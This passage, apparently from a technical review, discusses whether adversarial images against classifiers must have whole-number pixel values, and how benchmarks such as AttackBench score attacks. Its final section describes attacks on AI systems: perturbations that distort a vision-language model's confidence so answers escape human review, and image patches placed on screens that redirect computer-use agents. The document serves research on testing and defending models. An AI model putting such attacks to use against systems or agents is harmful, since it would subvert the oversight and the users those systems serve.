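DFA's advantage comes mainly from avoiding losses during rounding. Before rounding, the other three attacks succeeded on 95% to 100% of the photographs. DFA also succeeded on all 100 photographs against a defended system that had won a 2017 competition, although with a budget of 32 grey levels.

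DFA offers little to an attacker who can compute gradients. BIM also lost nothing to rounding, and it succeeded on 100% of the same photographs in untargeted attacks and 99% in targeted ones. DFA's untargeted images had an average L2 distortion of 8.33 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 4 grey levels per pixel value. DDN's average was below 0.4 on the same type of network, although on different photographs.

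The costs of the methods differ by several orders of magnitude:

| Method | What it needs | Model calls per image |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair, trying every pixel | Class probabilities | Up to 536,406 forward passes for each change |
| Best λ after an attack | Gradient | 1 gradient and up to 18 forward passes |
| λ matched to DDN's radius | Gradient | 1 gradient per step |
| Gradient's sign | Gradient | 1 gradient |
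| Repair stage of *DMS* | Gradient | 2 gradients for each point on the path |
| DFA | Class probabilities | 4,746 untargeted, 12,740 targeted |

The first row and DFA's figures are for 299 by 299 colour images. DFA's calls cover the whole attack, while the other methods start from an image that an attack has already produced. An attack with 100 gradient computations takes about as much computation as 200 forward passes, so finding the best λ afterwards adds roughly 10%.

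## Whether an adversarial example must be a valid image

Rounding matters only if the attacker has to deliver an image with whole-number pixel values. Many researchers count an attack as successful once an image with fractional values fools the network. The dispute is over whether the attacker can directly set the numbers that the network computes with or can only supply the file that the system receives.

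### The NIPS 2017 competition

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) state the permissive view in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, which describes a contest that Google Brain ran for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. They define a digital attacker as one who has direct access to the data that enter the model and can "choose specific float32 values as input for the model". A float32 value is a 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for computing with networks.

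Their example is an attacker who uploads a PNG file designed to make a web service misread it. They contrast this with a physical attack, in which the attacker's input reaches the model through a camera. The definition therefore separates attackers who control the data from those who control only a scene. It doesn't cover whether real image files can store fractional pixel values.

The competition itself was stricter, because entrants submitted programs that read PNG images and had to write their adversarial images as PNG files. Within each batch of 100 images, a pixel could change by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels, and the organisers moved any pixel beyond that limit back to it.

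The winning untargeted attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. At a budget of 4, each step was 0.4 of a grey level. Many pixels must therefore have ended on fractional values, which the program rounded to save the file. The attack still fooled the competing defences about 78% of the time, averaged over all budgets.

Kurakin and colleagues also note that rounding to 8 bits can defeat the L-BFGS attack, which looks for the smallest possible perturbation. They treat rounding as a way of degrading the image, much like a defence, and not as a condition every attack has to meet.

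### The case for fractional pixels

Fractional pixels are easiest to justify when the aim is to test a network rather than break into a system. As with verification tools, if a network resists all fractional images within a budget, it also resists all valid ones, so a developer who counts a fractional image as a failure is being cautious.

A test that allows only whole-number pixel values can also hide differences in robustness between networks. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4 grey levels, the only valid image within the budget is the original, so no network loses accuracy. A test that allows fractional values might, at the same budget, reduce one network's accuracy to zero and leave another's unchanged. This difference would matter if someone later used the networks with a file format that stores finer grey levels.

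Allowing fractional pixel values also simplifies the mathematics of training and verification. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. With fractions, a verification method can treat a budget of 8 grey levels as one interval per pixel, from −8 to 8. If only whole numbers are allowed, each pixel has up to 17 possible values, and a 299 by 299 colour image has up to 17 to the power of 268,203 combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

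Rounding is also unreliable as a defence because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, defences that reduce the precision of the input may stop some attacks but fail against an attacker who knows about them. Attackers know that image files usually have 8 bits per channel, and they can use gradient-aware rounding to plan for this. A developer who rounds images first and tests a network only against attacks that ignore rounding could therefore overestimate its robustness.

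But an attack that succeeds on continuous pixels isn't guaranteed to succeed once they are rounded to a valid image, so assuming continuous pixels, though cautious for a defender, is optimistic in a paper that presents a new attack as a threat to working systems.

### The case for whole numbers

Bonnet and colleagues think that the float32 definition confuses knowledge of a system with access to it. A white-box attacker can rebuild the network and feed any numbers to the copy, but the target is the original classifier, which accepts only images.

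Preprocessing does not let the attacker use arbitrary fractions either. Converting a byte to the 0 to 1 scale produces a floating-point number, but only 256 such numbers are possible. Bu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting the preprocessing as part of the classifier, so the classifier's input is an image rather than an array of floats.

Bonnet and colleagues reply that the misread PNG file attacks the program that loads the image, not the classifier. Software engineers already have rules for preventing this kind of attack. If the loader is faulty, it makes more sense to repair it than to make the network more robust.

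They also find the permissive view inconsistent. Researchers who allow any fraction still keep every pixel between 0 and 1, yet someone who can inject arbitrary floats could also send 1.7 or −3. This is a fair point about the threat model, but the two limits have different practical effects. Under a budget of 8 grey levels, dropping the range limit helps only with pixels within 8 levels of black or white, whereas dropping the whole-number limit can determine whether a very small perturbation exists at all.

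Bonnet and colleagues add that a check for whole-number pixels would be the simplest defence and would block most published attacks. Papers on defences typically measure ordinary accuracy on whole-number images and robustness on fractional ones, so such a check could separate the two groups without any analysis of their content. It would catch careless attackers but not those who round with the help of the gradient. A system that receives ordinary 8-bit files doesn't need the check, because the pixels in those files are already whole numbers.

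Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 to show how common the permissive assumption was. They report that 22 of them (88%) proposed attacks whose outputs were not digital images. (They name CVPR and ECCV, but ECCV meets only in even years, so one name is probably a mistake.) Of the other three papers, two concerned physical attacks with printed patches or screens, and the third introduced DDN.

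The pictures in the 22 papers had to be rounded for publication, and the rounded versions may no longer fool any model. Readers therefore can't tell from these pictures whether the attacks would work when saved as image files.

The count describes the attacks' outputs but doesn't measure how many would fail after rounding. An attack that moves most pixels by 8 grey levels counts the same as one that moves them by a third of a level. The tool tests by Bu and colleagues are better evidence of harm because they measured the losses.

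Bu and colleagues object mainly that ignoring rounding distorts research by inflating success rates, so readers misjudge both the attacks and the networks. Rounding can also change how attacks rank, as it did for DDN and boundary projection on CIFAR-10.

When an adversarial image fails after saving, it may matter less in practice to a white-box attacker, who can quickly make another, as Bu and colleagues point out. An attacker who has to query someone else's system thousands of times per image can't replace failures as quickly.

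### What the attacker controls in practice

The whole-number rule restricts some attackers much more than others, depending on how the image reaches the network. The table gives the smallest change an attacker can make to a single value the network receives, assuming every later stage keeps fractions.

| What the attacker supplies | Finest change, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 8-bit file at the network's own input size | 1 |
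| 8-bit file that the system shrinks by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 | 0.25 |
| 8-bit file that the system shrinks by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 | 0.0625 |
| 16-bit file that uses only 12 of its bits | 0.062 |
| 16-bit file that uses its full range | 0.0039 |
| float32 value between 0.5 and 1, sent directly | 0.000015 |

Even float32 values form a grid, but its spacing is far too fine to trouble an attack.

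The argument of Bonnet and colleagues best fits a photo uploaded to a website. Even an attacker who knows the source code of a social network's image tagger has to upload the picture in a format the site can read. If that format is 8-bit PNG and the site doesn't alter the file, the rule that pixel values must be whole numbers applies exactly. If the site recompresses the picture as a JPEG, the rule is too lenient, because even a valid adversarial image may no longer fool the tagger.

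Many systems shrink or crop a picture before the network receives it, and the result can have fractional values. Bonnet and colleagues accept this but point out that the step happens inside the classifier, where the attacker has no access. The attacker can still produce some fractional values indirectly. For example, raising five of the 16 pixels in a 4 by 4 block by one level each raises the block's average by 0.3125, which is close to a target of 0.3.

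If the resizer rounds its result, the half-level threshold also changes. Suppose a block has nine pixels at 120 and seven at 121, so its average is 120.4375, which rounds to 120. Raising two pixels by one level each brings the average to 120.5625, which rounds to 121. An average change of 0.125 has become a full grey level, whereas rounding would have erased the same change to a pixel that started at a whole number. A realistic test would therefore require whole numbers in the uploaded file and include the resizer in the system under attack, because testing the network alone gets this case wrong with either continuous or whole-number pixels.

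When a model's input comes from a camera, the attacker can't set the pixel values directly, whether as bytes or floats. Kurakin and colleagues explain that these values depend on the camera's angle, the light and other conditions, so the attacker has less precise control. Bu and colleagues write that the discretization problem doesn't affect printed or displayed examples. A digital camera still rounds values when it records the scene, but a perturbation must usually be much larger than half a grey level to survive changes of angle and light. The dispute applies again if someone tampers with the feed after the camera, because a digital feed normally carries whole numbers.

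Limiting pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a convention of 8-bit files. A 16-bit medical image has 65,536 levels, so one stored step is 1/257 of an 8-bit grey level. AdvAD-X's perturbations averaged about 0.22 grey levels, too small for an 8-bit file, but they would span about 57 steps in a 16-bit file, so rounding would barely alter them. The attacker still has to submit a file, as Bonnet and colleagues insist, but testing a network that accepts 16-bit images with 8-bit ones would make it look safer than it is.

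The answer could change again if the hospital's software converts the scan before classifying it. Suppose the software maps 400 of the stored levels to the range 0 to 255 to bring out one kind of tissue. Each stored level then corresponds to about 0.64 of a grey level, so most of the extra precision is lost.

At a budget of 8 grey levels, the two sides will usually get similar results. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, a sixteenth of the budget, and doesn't move pixels that are already at the limit. It can't make a change exceed the budget either, since a change of 7.6, for example, becomes 8. Images that end just past the decision boundary can still fail after rounding, but an attack that uses the whole budget to push further past the boundary has a margin.

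Much coarser rounding can protect a picture from an attack. In one example from *Dithering Defense*, the model recognised an attacked picture of an aeroplane with 91.8% confidence at nine brightness levels and 98.4% at six, but six levels did not protect every picture.

### How recent benchmarks score attacks

Benchmarks for attacks on classifiers still tend to accept unrounded pixel values. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The benchmark requires pixels to lie between 0 and 1, but its published procedure has no rounding step. It stops each attack after 2,000 forward and backward passes, then measures the distance between the original image and the best adversarial image found.

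This affects the scores, because AttackBench judges each attack against the best results of all the others. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack achieved and treats these distances as the work of one ideal attack. It then plots the share of images that the network still classifies correctly against the permitted distance. If A is the area under an attack's curve, A* the area for the ideal attack, ρ the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the distance at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on every image, the score is

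(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and fractional attacks fool it at L2 distances of 0.6 and 4 grey levels. Two different valid images are at least 1 apart, so an attack restricted to valid images can at best reach distances of 1 and 4. The ideal area is then 0.6 + ½ × 3.4 = 2.3, and the restricted attack's area is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Its score is (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.3) = 0.88, even if it finds the closest valid images that fool the network.

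Individual attacks may still round their own output. DDN, which has an option to do so, ranked first for L2 distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation with its default settings, so the ranking may mix valid images with images that have fractional pixel values.

The minimum-norm attack in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) also leaves pixels fractional. It minimises the L0 norm, the number of pixel values that differ from the original. Like iterative LOTS, it uses peak scaling, but its first step can move the most affected pixel across the whole range from black to white. After each step, it cancels the smallest changes and tests whether the fractional image succeeds. It doesn't round before this test or before returning its result.

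Cinà and colleagues justify giving the attacker full access to the network as a worst-case test of its robustness. The same reasoning could justify allowing fractional pixels, and the choice probably matters less for σ-zero than for an attack that minimises L2 distance. Against an ordinary ResNet-18, σ-zero typically changed only five values in an ImageNet image. Rounding five values can move the image by at most 0.5 × √5 = 1.12 grey levels, and it can't increase the number of changed values. But σ-zero doesn't push images past the decision boundary by any set margin, so rounding might still return some of them to their original label. Rounding each result and testing it again would take one extra forward pass per image.

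*RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack, with limits on L-infinity or L2 distance, to rank more than 120 networks. How fractional pixel values are handled is unlikely to matter much for the L-infinity rankings, because *GreedyPixel* found that most pixel changes in AutoAttack images were at the limit.

These benchmarks and attacks are prominent examples, but nobody seems to have repeated the count by Bonnet and colleagues for conference papers from 2025 or 2026, so the share of recent papers that still accept fractional images is unknown.

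### Multimodal models and screen-reading agents

Some recent studies of models that process both images and text give more weight to how the image is stored. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* treats 8-bit storage as a practical obstacle, and two other studies require adversarial examples to be valid images.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbing a picture could distort a model's confidence score while its answer stayed exactly the same. Systems may use this score to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to a person. The researchers tested four models that answer questions about pictures, with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. They saved each final image with 8 bits per value and had the model answer again to confirm that not one character had changed.

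Before the attack, a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, this fell to 9% or less. These figures are medians over seven kinds of confidence score, taken separately for each combination of model and question set.

The saved files also show that a large budget doesn't guarantee a large perturbation. Of 120,000 final images, 7,370 (6.1%) were identical to the originals. The search had found no useful change for 328 of these, and rounding had erased the changes in the other 7,042. The search could keep only an image that left the answer intact, which may explain why it sometimes ended with a tiny change. In the images that did change, the most altered pixel moved by an average of 7.6 to 7.9 grey levels, depending on the model and question set.

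A study that skipped the saving step could have counted the 7,042 vanished perturbations as real, though they are too few to overturn the main result. The larger perturbations were sometimes visible, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not claim that people would overlook them. The mean SSIM was 0.892, well below that of PGD-Imp's images.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. It defines a screenshot as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255 and requires every perturbation to consist of whole numbers too. The requirement makes sense here because the agent receives an 8-bit screenshot, which would not preserve finer steps even if an attacker published a picture in a format that had them.

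The attacker in this study controls only a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post. The agent shrinks the screenshot before its model processes it, so Aichberger and colleagues include resizing in the system under attack. As the resizing case requires, the patch the attacker supplies has whole-number pixel values, and the system then applies its own processing.

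In tests on agents built with openly available models, every patch worked with the instruction and screenshot it was made for, but none worked on a different screenshot. Patches optimised over many instructions and screenshots worked on new combinations every time when the model always chose its most probable output, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled its output at random. They did not work on a model left out of the optimisation.

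The whole-number rule therefore didn't prevent these attacks. Every patch in the study had to obey the rule, so how much harder it made the attacks is unknown.
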